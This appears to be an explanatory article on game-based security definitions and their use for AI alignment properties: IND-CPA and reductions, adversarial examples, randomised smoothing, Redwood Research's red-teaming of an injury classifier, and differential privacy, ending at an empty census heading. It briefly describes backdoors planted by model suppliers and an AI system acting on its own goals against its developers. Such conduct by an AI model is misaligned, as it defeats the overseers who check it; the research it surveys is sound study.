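# Game-based and adversarial definitions of AI alignment properties

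## What a game-based security definition is

A game-based security definition defines security through a contest between a system and an adversary, any person or program that tries to make the system fail. The definition lists what the adversary knows, what it may do and what counts as a win. The system is secure if no permitted adversary wins much more often than a stated baseline, such as blind guessing. Cryptographers developed this style of definition for encryption in the early 1980s and now use it for most of what they build.

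AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. People want models that are robust, harmless and honest, that conceal no unwanted behaviour and that let their operators switch them off. These properties are mostly described informally, but a number of researchers have tried to define them formally, as cryptographers did for security. Their definitions follow the cryptographic pattern to very different degrees, so this section explains that pattern first.

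### What Goldwasser and Micali changed

Before 1982, according to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), cryptographers proposed schemes, other people attacked them, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, instead wrote down what an encryption scheme is supposed to do, then built one and proved that it met the description. Rogaway admits that this simplifies the history, since Blum, Micali and Yao did similar work on random-looking numbers at about the same time.

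In the early 1980s, public-key encryption relied on trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, compared this protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief, since family and close friends still recognise the wearer and strangers can still see height and hair colour. Similarly, a function may be hard to reverse on most numbers but easy on those that encode English sentences, and an eavesdropper who cannot recover a whole message may still learn something about it. In their example, p is a large prime and g is a suitable base. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, but anyone can quickly tell whether x is odd or even.

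Goldwasser and Micali required that an eavesdropper learn nothing about the message from its encrypted text. To define "nothing", they needed a baseline for how often an adversary could be right without looking at that text. If 70 per cent of the messages on a line are in English, an adversary that always answers "English" is right 70 per cent of the time but has learned nothing. They counted only an adversary's success beyond this baseline and called the excess its advantage.

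The journal version of *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) contains two definitions of security. Under the one Goldwasser and Micali named semantic security, the adversary picks any property of messages, sees an encrypted message and guesses whether the message has that property. The scheme is secure if this adversary does no better than one that never saw the encrypted message. Under the other, a two-message test, the adversary searches for a pair of messages whose encryptions it can tell apart, and the scheme is secure if no efficient search finds such a pair. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme that passes the two-message test is also semantically secure. This is useful because semantic security is what people want from a cipher, but the two-message test is much easier to work with.

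### The indistinguishability game

Albrecht's cryptography lecture *Definitions!* sets out the modern form of the two-message test for ciphers in which sender and receiver share one key. Cryptographers call this test indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. A program called the challenger runs the game.

1. The challenger picks a secret key k at random.
2. It flips a coin to obtain a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
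3. The adversary sends a pair of messages, m₀ and m₁, of equal length. The challenger encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and returns the resulting ciphertext.
4. The adversary may repeat step 3 with new pairs, choosing each in the light of the earlier replies. If it puts the same message in both places, it simply receives an encryption of that message.
5. The adversary outputs a guess b′. It wins if b′ = b.

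The adversary's advantage is |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|, the distance between its probability of guessing the bit correctly and that of a coin flip. An adversary that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always right has the maximum advantage, 1/2. The definition uses the absolute value because an adversary that is nearly always wrong also reveals the bit, since reversing its guesses makes them nearly always right.

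An adversary can win this game against a cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. It first sends the pair ("accept", "accept") and keeps the reply, which must be the encryption of "accept". It then sends ("accept", "reject") and answers 0 if the new ciphertext matches the old one, or 1 if it doesn't. Two different messages cannot share a ciphertext, because the receiver could not then decrypt it, so the adversary is always right and its advantage is |1 − 1/2| = 1/2. The attack doesn't need the key, and it works however well the cipher scrambles messages.

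The loss matters outside the game too. In Albrecht's illustration, Bob asks Alice without encryption whether she likes pizza, and she sends back an encrypted yes. He then asks whether she wants to commit crimes, and she sends the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can tell that she gave the same answer to both questions. Goldwasser and Micali introduced the remedy of mixing fresh randomness into every encryption, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts.

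Guessing a single bit is a useful basis for a definition because it seems so easy. Rogaway calls a definition strong when the adversary's job seems easy, since a scheme that prevents the easy feat also prevents the harder ones. Albrecht shows that insecure schemes can meet more natural-sounding requirements. A "cipher" that returns the message unchanged satisfies "The attacker does not learn the key". One that encrypts the first half of the message and sends the second half unencrypted satisfies "The attacker does not learn the message". Both immediately fail the indistinguishability game.

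### The parts of a definition

The threat model specifies what the adversary knows and may do. In IND-CPA, the adversary knows the algorithm but not the key, and it can have messages of its choice encrypted but cannot have anything decrypted. Few real eavesdroppers can get messages of their choice encrypted. Rogaway defends this sort of exaggeration for basic building blocks, arguing that a simple, pessimistic definition is more useful than a complicated one that fits a particular application more closely. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) adds that any attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for a strategy the designer did not foresee, so the only assumption worth making about the attacker concerns its computing power.

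Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an adversary with unlimited time can try every key. In the older, asymptotic style, the adversary's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and its advantage must shrink faster than one over any such power. The concrete style uses specific numbers. In Albrecht's example, an adversary that runs for 2⁶⁴ steps must have an advantage below 2⁻⁶⁴. To make success nearly certain, an attacker would often have to repeat the attack about 2⁶⁴ times, for a total of 2¹²⁸ steps. Albrecht estimates that all the ARM processors made by 2020 could perform about 2¹⁰⁰ steps in a century. Concrete bounds suit objects that come in one size, as Rogaway points out for block ciphers such as AES. A trained neural network also comes in one size and has no key length to increase until attacks become impractical.

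The winning condition is the test for whether the adversary has succeeded. In the game above, the test compares two bits, so any computer can run it and observers could not disagree about the result.

A secure system must also do its job. A "cipher" that replaces every message with zeros gives the adversary no advantage, but it is useless. Definitions therefore also require completeness, meaning that the system succeeds when nobody is cheating or attacking. For encryption, this means that decrypting a ciphertext returns the original message. When the system's job is to check claims, the matching protection is soundness, meaning that no cheating strategy gets a false claim accepted except with small probability. Goldreich uses the idea for interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a sceptical verifier. Soundness means little without completeness, because a verifier can be perfectly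 sound by rejecting everything, just as a chatbot can be perfectly harmless by refusing every request.

### Proof by reduction

Cryptographers use a reduction to cover every efficient adversary, including those nobody has thought of yet, which no finite amount of testing can do. A reduction is a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem believed to be hard. The original reduction, in Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper, is short enough to follow.

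The hard problem is to decide whether a number z, taken from a suitable set, is a square modulo n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. A square modulo n is the remainder that some square number leaves when divided by n. Someone who knows the two primes can easily tell whether z is a square, but no one has found an easy way to do so without them since Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. The encryption scheme sends a 0 as a randomly chosen square and a 1 as a randomly chosen non-square. The receiver knows the primes and can therefore read the bits.

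Now suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of two ℓ-bit messages apart, meaning it answers "1" noticeably more often for one than for the other, and let ε be the difference in frequency. Flipping one bit at a time turns the first message into the second in at most ℓ steps, so at least one of these single-bit flips must change the frequency of the answer "1" by at least ε/ℓ.

To test whether a number z is a square, we can encrypt either of those two neighbouring messages in the usual way, but put z in place of the one bit on which they differ. The result is an encryption of the neighbour with a 0 in that place if z is a square, and of the neighbour with a 1 if it is not. The adversary reacts differently to the two, so we can use its answer to guess whether z is a square with better than chance accuracy. An efficient adversary against the cipher therefore gives us an efficient method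 for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for two centuries.

The result holds only if recognising squares modulo n is hard, which nobody has proved. If it turns out to be easy, the scheme is insecure. Goldreich argues that this is still a better assumption than simply assuming the cipher is secure, because people can form a sensible opinion about a simple problem that many have attacked, but not about a complicated new system whose specification may even contradict itself. The need for a well-studied assumption is a serious obstacle for AI systems, because a definition can copy the game without identifying which well-studied hard problem, if any, a misbehaving model would have to solve.

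### How definitions get revised

The adversary in the 1984 paper is a line-tapper who listens and computes but never interferes. Real attackers can also tamper with messages or send their own. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could send a web server many altered ciphertexts, see which ones it rejected as badly formatted, and use those responses to work out the secret of a session recorded earlier. The attack worked even though the server never revealed a decrypted message. Theorists had already defined a stronger game for such cases, and Bleichenbacher's result helped move practice towards it.

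In that game, IND-CCA (for chosen-ciphertext attack), the adversary may also ask for decryptions, except of the challenge ciphertexts, which would reveal the secret bit. Albrecht sketches how to meet this definition by combining IND-CPA security with a guarantee that nobody without the key can produce a new valid ciphertext. Decryption requests then don't help the adversary, because it gets an error message if it submits a ciphertext it made itself and learns only what it already knew if it submits one it received earlier.

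Rogaway reports a similar correction to his own work. He and Mihir Bellare had defined security for protocols that distribute temporary keys, and in their game the adversary's attempt to recognise a key had to be its last move. The cryptographer Charles Rackoff found an example that satisfied the definition but was unsafe for some applications that would use the key, so Rogaway and Bellare removed the restriction. In Rogaway's experience, first attempts at a complex definition usually contain poor choices or outright errors, which people find and repair if the definition matters enough.

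Even an imperfect definition can be useful if it exposes bad designs. Practitioners had wanted encryption that protects both secrecy and authenticity for decades, but a definition of the combined goal appeared only around 2000, because, Rogaway thinks, nobody had noticed that it needed one. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme for this goal soon afterwards, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and a second group broke it independently. He credits the definition, because he knew from it what to look for. In a later essay, *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway stresses that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and he suspects that definitions could change other fields as they changed his own.

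### What a proof leaves out

A security proof covers only the attacks that its model includes, a limit that Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have written about for many years. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to the security of real systems and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. Their later survey of these critiques, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, has a chapter on inadequate definitions that deals with side channels, which are physical leaks such as the time or electrical power that a computation takes. Proofs can also contain errors. The survey's table of fallacious proofs begins with OAEP, a padding method for public-key encryption.

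Goldreich rejects the attack on rigour. He argues that intuition is least reliable when there is an adversary, because the adversary's intuition is the one that matters. He has the better argument about method, since Koblitz and Menezes's examples are reasons to repair definitions and check proofs more carefully, and the alternative is to go back to waiting for attacks. But the two sides disagree less about the limits of the model than their tone suggests. Rogaway, who has spent his career on such proofs, also says that the standard model ignores the time real computation takes, the power it uses and the radiation it emits.

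A guarantee can also fail because of how ordinary software uses the cipher. In the indistinguishability game, the two messages must have equal length, because a ciphertext normally reveals how long the message was. Albrecht shows students a program that compresses a message before encrypting it with an IND-CPA-secure cipher. Two messages of equal length can compress to different lengths, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. The length of the ciphertext then reveals information about the content, even though the cipher is still IND-CPA-secure.

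### Other games, other adversaries

The word "game" has three meanings in work on AI systems, and a result about one does not carry over to another. A cryptographic game, the kind described so far, comes with a claim that bounds the advantage of every efficient adversary. Much robustness research uses worst-case optimisation, in which the "adversary" is a search for the slightly altered input that does the most damage, and the model is trained to keep the damage small even on that input. There is usually no secret to guess and no reduction to a hard problem. In game theory, the players are agents with payoffs, and the analyst asks what each would do to maximise its payoff. The conclusions depend on having those payoffs right, whereas a cryptographic definition covers every strategy an efficient adversary could run, whatever its motive.

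Adversaries also differ. One is an outsider, such as a user who words a request to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot. Another supplies data or models. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a company that builds a machine-learning system for a client, plants a secret way to control it, and sells the key to the highest bidder. This adversary acts before the client runs any tests. The third is the AI system itself, if it has goals of its own and acts on them against its developers' wishes. Goldreich's rule of assuming nothing about the adversary except a limit on its computing power is hardest to apply here, because the system may be able to compute more than the people who check it.

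It is also much harder to define a win when the game involves an AI system. Goldwasser became interested in alignment and looked for a definition. She found the phrase "aligning with human values", but told Quanta Magazine (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025), "I don't even know what that means", and added that human values seem to be a moving target. The difficulty is as much technical as philosophical. A game needs a predicate, a yes-or-no test that someone can apply to what the system did, and "this answer is harmless" can't be checked by comparing two bits. Researchers can assume that such a test exists, replace it with a narrower one that a computer can evaluate, or leave the verdict to human judges, and each choice changes what a proof would establish.

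Three questions therefore apply to every game-based definition of an alignment property. Can anyone check whether the adversary has won? Does the adversary in the definition match the one people fear, or does it only listen when the real attacker also interferes? Does the guarantee still hold when the system is used as part of something larger, as the secure cipher was when a program compressed its messages?

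## Robustness to altered inputs

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "bird" or "bicycle". It is robust to altered inputs if an adversary cannot make it give a wrong label by changing the input within stated limits. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the interest in very small changes to Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took images that a leading neural network labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that people typically saw no difference, but the network labelled the altered images wrongly.

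### The norm-bounded game

Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. The classifier is robust at x if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here δ lists the change to each value in the image, the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the adversary is allowed.

Researchers measure the size of a change to an input in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ₀ norm is the number of values changed. A colour image has three brightness values per pixel, each usually between 0 and 255. One standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the adversary change every value by up to 8 on this scale, which researchers write as ε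 = 8/255.

Robustness can be defined as a game that starts with a labelled image drawn at random from a test set. The adversary, who usually knows everything about the model, changes the image within an allowed limit and wins if the model then gives the wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the adversary loses.

A computer can check a win by measuring the change and comparing two labels. It needs no human judge because the altered image keeps the original's label. Gilmer and colleagues credit this method to Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, who reasoned that a small enough change should never alter what a picture shows. However, the test covers only images very close to ones that people have already labelled, a tiny fraction of all possible images.

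The score has no natural baseline because there is no secret to guess. It is also an average over test images, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one on which the model fails.

### Training against the worst case

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a problem with a minimum and a maximum:

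min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and the loss L is large when the model does badly on the correct label y. In the inner maximum, the adversary chooses the change within the budget that makes the loss largest. E averages that loss over the training data, and in the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the θ that makes the average as low as possible.

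Trainers usually approximate the inner maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back within the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. Madry and colleagues found that training against this multi-step attack makes models resistant to it, contrary to an earlier study on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

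A model that resists a known attack may still not meet the definition, which covers every change within the budget. Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method and few expect one. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. They also describe "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. This shows that the evaluation is flawed, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

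Measuring robustness is computationally hard, but an attacker needs only one successful change to the input and can often find it with a rough search. The hardness therefore hinders the defender, unlike in cryptography, where it protects the cipher.

### A certificate for every small change

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given distance of an input alters the model's label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two ways to obtain such proofs for neural networks. Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but at the time nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a safe input, so in the terms of the previous section they are sound but incomplete. Of the methods Cohen and colleagues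 reviewed, only randomised smoothing could handle full-size ImageNet pictures. Others had proposed the technique, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible guarantee for it.

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g.

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the image x and add independent random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
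3. Run f on every noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give.
4. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ₂ distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. Suppose brightness values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and f gives the leading label to 99 per cent of noisy copies and the runner-up to the other 1 per cent. Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

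This is a small distance for an image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an adversary spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each moves by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, roughly three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. The adversary could instead change a single value from black to full brightness. The certificate covers both changes and every combination in between.

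The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed probabilities. When the adversary shifts the image by δ, all the noisy copies shift with it, and some may now land where f gives another label. Cohen and colleagues show that the leading label loses the most probability when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates the two labels. In that case its probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example above, a shift of length 1 lowers it from 99 per cent to about 63 per cent, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50 per cent, which makes the other label equally likely. Real networks are rarely this bad, but the theorem assumes nothing about f, and nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f.

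Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A very probably exceeds. They capped the chance of a false certificate at 0.1 per cent. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds to certify, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain prediction from 100 copies. Sampling 100,000 copies also limits the certified radius to about 4σ, because even if they all receive the same label, a few other copies might not.

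Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as reducing robust classification to ordinary learning on noisy images. Unlike a cryptographic reduction, their argument does not rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard, and its guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. However, the guarantee is only that the label will not change, and the label may have been wrong from the start. The procedure also abstains when the leading label is not far enough ahead in the sample, and an adversary can make this more likely by altering the image within the certified radius.

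On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues labelled 49 per cent of test images both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The figure fell to 37 per cent at radius 1, 19 per cent at radius 2 and 12 per cent at radius 3. More noise makes larger radii possible but images harder to recognise. The model that did best at radius 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44 per cent for the model that did best at radius 3.

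### Scores in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes results comparable by running the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, against every model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model under the ε = 8/255 rule correctly labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images and 75.28 per cent of attacked ones. The average over 98 models is 53.44 per cent on attacked images. The newest of these models dates from 2024.

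Attacks on ImageNet models use a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, but the models still score lower, averaging 46.69 per cent on attacked images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of seventeen RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 images. The eleven lowest-ranked scored between 38.8 and 53.6 per cent under attack.

Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, which papers on new defences seldom state. He compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, even the most robust model was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

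Certified accuracy has improved since 2019, largely because researchers now clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet for this approach of 64.4 per cent at radius 0.5 and 52.4 per cent at radius 1, both about 15 points above the 2019 figures. At the same noise level, accuracy at radius 2 is zero because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified.

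Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. An adversary might then alter the image to change the noise level, so Sun and colleagues choose the level with a second smoothed model and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise level and the classification. On ImageNet, their system certifies 17.0 per cent of images at radius 2. At radius 1 it certifies 48.0 per cent, less than the simpler method with its noise fixed at 0.5. Certification is also slow. With 10,000 samples, it took 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 seconds for their system. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast.

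*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling altogether by building networks in which a change in the input can never cause a larger change in the output. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no small change to the input can overturn it, and this guarantee carries no statistical risk of error. The largest network, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 1, compared with 14.2 per cent for the earlier network of this kind in the paper's comparison. It labels only 41.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so this method still loses far more accuracy than smoothing does.

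These are real advances on a well-defined problem, but they fall far short of security in the cryptographic sense. The best model on the leaderboard still fails on about one in four CIFAR-10 images under attack.

### Whether the game matches a real threat

Gilmer and colleagues object that the norm-bounded game, which they found in well over fifty papers, does not correspond to any specific security concern. Attackers rarely start from a random picture or have to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom each has and look for a realistic case of each kind.

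| The attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Cropping a pirated boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a human | A disguise that fools face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
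| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm-bounded game comes closest to the first row, the only one without an example, but it fits even that row poorly because norms do not measure how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is usually a large change in any norm. Two images at the same ℓ₂ distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

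A common example in the literature is an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car needs to cope with a missing sign even when there is no attacker.

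They also describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model will get it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this, and many were more vulnerable than an undefended model because the defence had lowered ordinary accuracy. Bunzel's figures show that this loss of accuracy is still common.

In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' defence for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the ℓ∞ rule it was designed for. They altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, and the model failed every time. An even simpler attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, used no knowledge of the model and typically needed six attempts to succeed.

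Goodfellow, a co-author of this critique, disagreed with part of it in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors on ordinary data is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary data and robustness to attack also depends on how often attackers appear. In the paper's example, an adversarially trained model beats an undefended one only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs come from an attacker who follows the assumed rules.

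Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded game as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Its value as a toy problem is still the best argument for the game. A model that fails under tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones, so the game is a necessary test for a system whose attackers control the pixels. Fixed rules also let researchers compare hundreds of models and catch false claims, as RobustBench does.

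Solutions have mostly not carried over as hoped, because the best defences train directly on the measure the test uses. Researchers have since extended smoothing to other kinds of change, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotations, shifts and tampered training data. Each new certificate still covers only the changes its designers specified. The norm-bounded game helps diagnose weak models, but passing it is poor evidence that a deployed system is secure.

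The definition has had little visible use outside research. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had both used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed the threats to it. Bunzel addresses organisations that are still deciding whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Researchers have tried certificates in applied settings. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed detector of network attacks withstood test attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the certified figure also counts inputs that the detector got wrong before any attack.

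### Games without a norm

Some researchers responded by removing the limit on the size of the change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest in which attackers could submit any image that unmistakably showed either a bird or a bicycle. Defenders had to build a model that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" and never confidently gave the wrong answer. Each model also had to label at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary images correctly, which ruled out models that always abstained.

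Attackers received the complete model and its code. An attack succeeded if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously on what the picture showed and the model gave the other answer. One such image was enough to break a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Before this stage could begin, defenders had to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up, two that altered pixels and one that moved or rotated the image. Brown and colleagues thus kept restricted attacks as an entry test but denied that they were a sufficient test of robustness.

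The contest came much closer to the adversary people fear, but it gave up two advantages of the norm-bounded game. First, human judges replaced the automatic check, and human judging is feasible for birds and bicycles but harder for vaguer categories. Rando and colleagues discuss this difficulty for language models in a position paper, described in the section on harmful output. Second, no certificate can cover "any picture of a bird", because nobody has a formal description of that set. A defence that survived 90 days would have earned trust by resisting the people who happened to attack it, as ciphers did before Goldwasser and Micali. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest on unrestricted attacks against ImageNet models, which researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University organised.

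In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applied the same idea to text. They were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, they used a language model that continued fan-fiction stories, and counted any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, read each proposed sentence and rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury. The adversary won by finding a sentence that the classifier accepted but human readers judged to describe an injury.

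The team trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote deceptive examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

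The team could set a very strict threshold for the classifier because the story generator could always produce another continuation. The classifier rejected any continuation that it gave an injury score above about 0.2 per cent. At that threshold it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but human raters found the surviving stories almost as good as unfiltered ones.

At this setting, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations in an ordinary test set both before and after adversarial training. With so few failures, this test could hardly have shown an improvement. But the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The remaining failures were also milder and more often involved implied injuries.

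Doubling the attacker's work is progress, but 26 minutes of a contractor's time is little effort for anyone with a motive, and Ziegler and colleagues state that they did not eliminate failures. They also assume that overseers can recognise a catastrophe when shown one, which is reasonable for an injury in a short story but less so for the actions of a system more capable than its overseers.

A low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection against an adversary who searches for failures. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model misclassified fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. At that rate, a test set of practical size would be unlikely to contain even one error. The section on hidden triggers describes attempts to estimate such probabilities without observing a failure.

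## Privacy and copying of training data

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation on a dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed it in 2006. Unlike the robustness games, it has been used at large scale. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census, and Google has trained a language model with it. Its guarantee also covers every attack on the published result, whereas a robustness certificate covers only the changes its designers listed.

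### The definition and the guessing game

Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy loss ε limits how much more likely any output can become when one record changes. The small allowance δ lets rare outputs exceed that limit.

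The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise. Suppose a survey counts the smokers among a million people, so that changing one person's answer moves the count by at most 1. The surveyors add a random error whose probability shrinks by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. Moving the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 the published count is typically wrong by about one person, so the smoking rate is still accurate.

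*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a matching game for a trained model.

1. The adversary chooses n − 1 training records and two candidates for the last one, z₀ and z₁.
2. The challenger flips a coin to obtain a bit b and trains the model on the n − 1 records plus z_b.
3. The adversary inspects the finished model and outputs a guess b′. It wins if b′ = b.

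This game is very close to the indistinguishability game for ciphers, and a computer can again check a win by comparing two bits. The adversary is much stronger than a likely attacker, since it wrote every other record itself and sees the whole model. Real attackers attempt a weaker version called membership inference, testing whether a particular record was in the training data, for instance by looking for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

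When δ = 0, the definition implies that the adversary guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This is because the two datasets are equally likely at the start, and no output can change the odds between them by more than a factor of e^ε.

| ε | Highest possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees almost nothing. Actual attacks may succeed far less often than the guarantee allows, but then trust in the system rests on the failure of known attacks, as it did in cryptography before 1982.

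### A budget that adds up

If an agency publishes two results from the same data, with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂, the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the losses add. This property is called composition. A single release at ε = 0.8 limits the adversary to guessing correctly 69 per cent of the time, but ten such releases together reach ε = 8. An agency can therefore fix a total, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among the tables it wants to publish.

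The guarantee also holds after any later processing of the output that doesn't use the data again, because the adversary in the game could have done the same processing itself. The secure cipher in Albrecht's example lacked this kind of protection when a program compressed messages before encrypting them.

The checkable win and the additive budget probably both helped adoption. Engineers can play the game against their own systems to find mistakes, and managers get a number they can allocate, publish and debate. But the number applies to one record, so protection is weaker for a person who contributed several, because their losses add up.

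### The 2020 census and the 2026 ban

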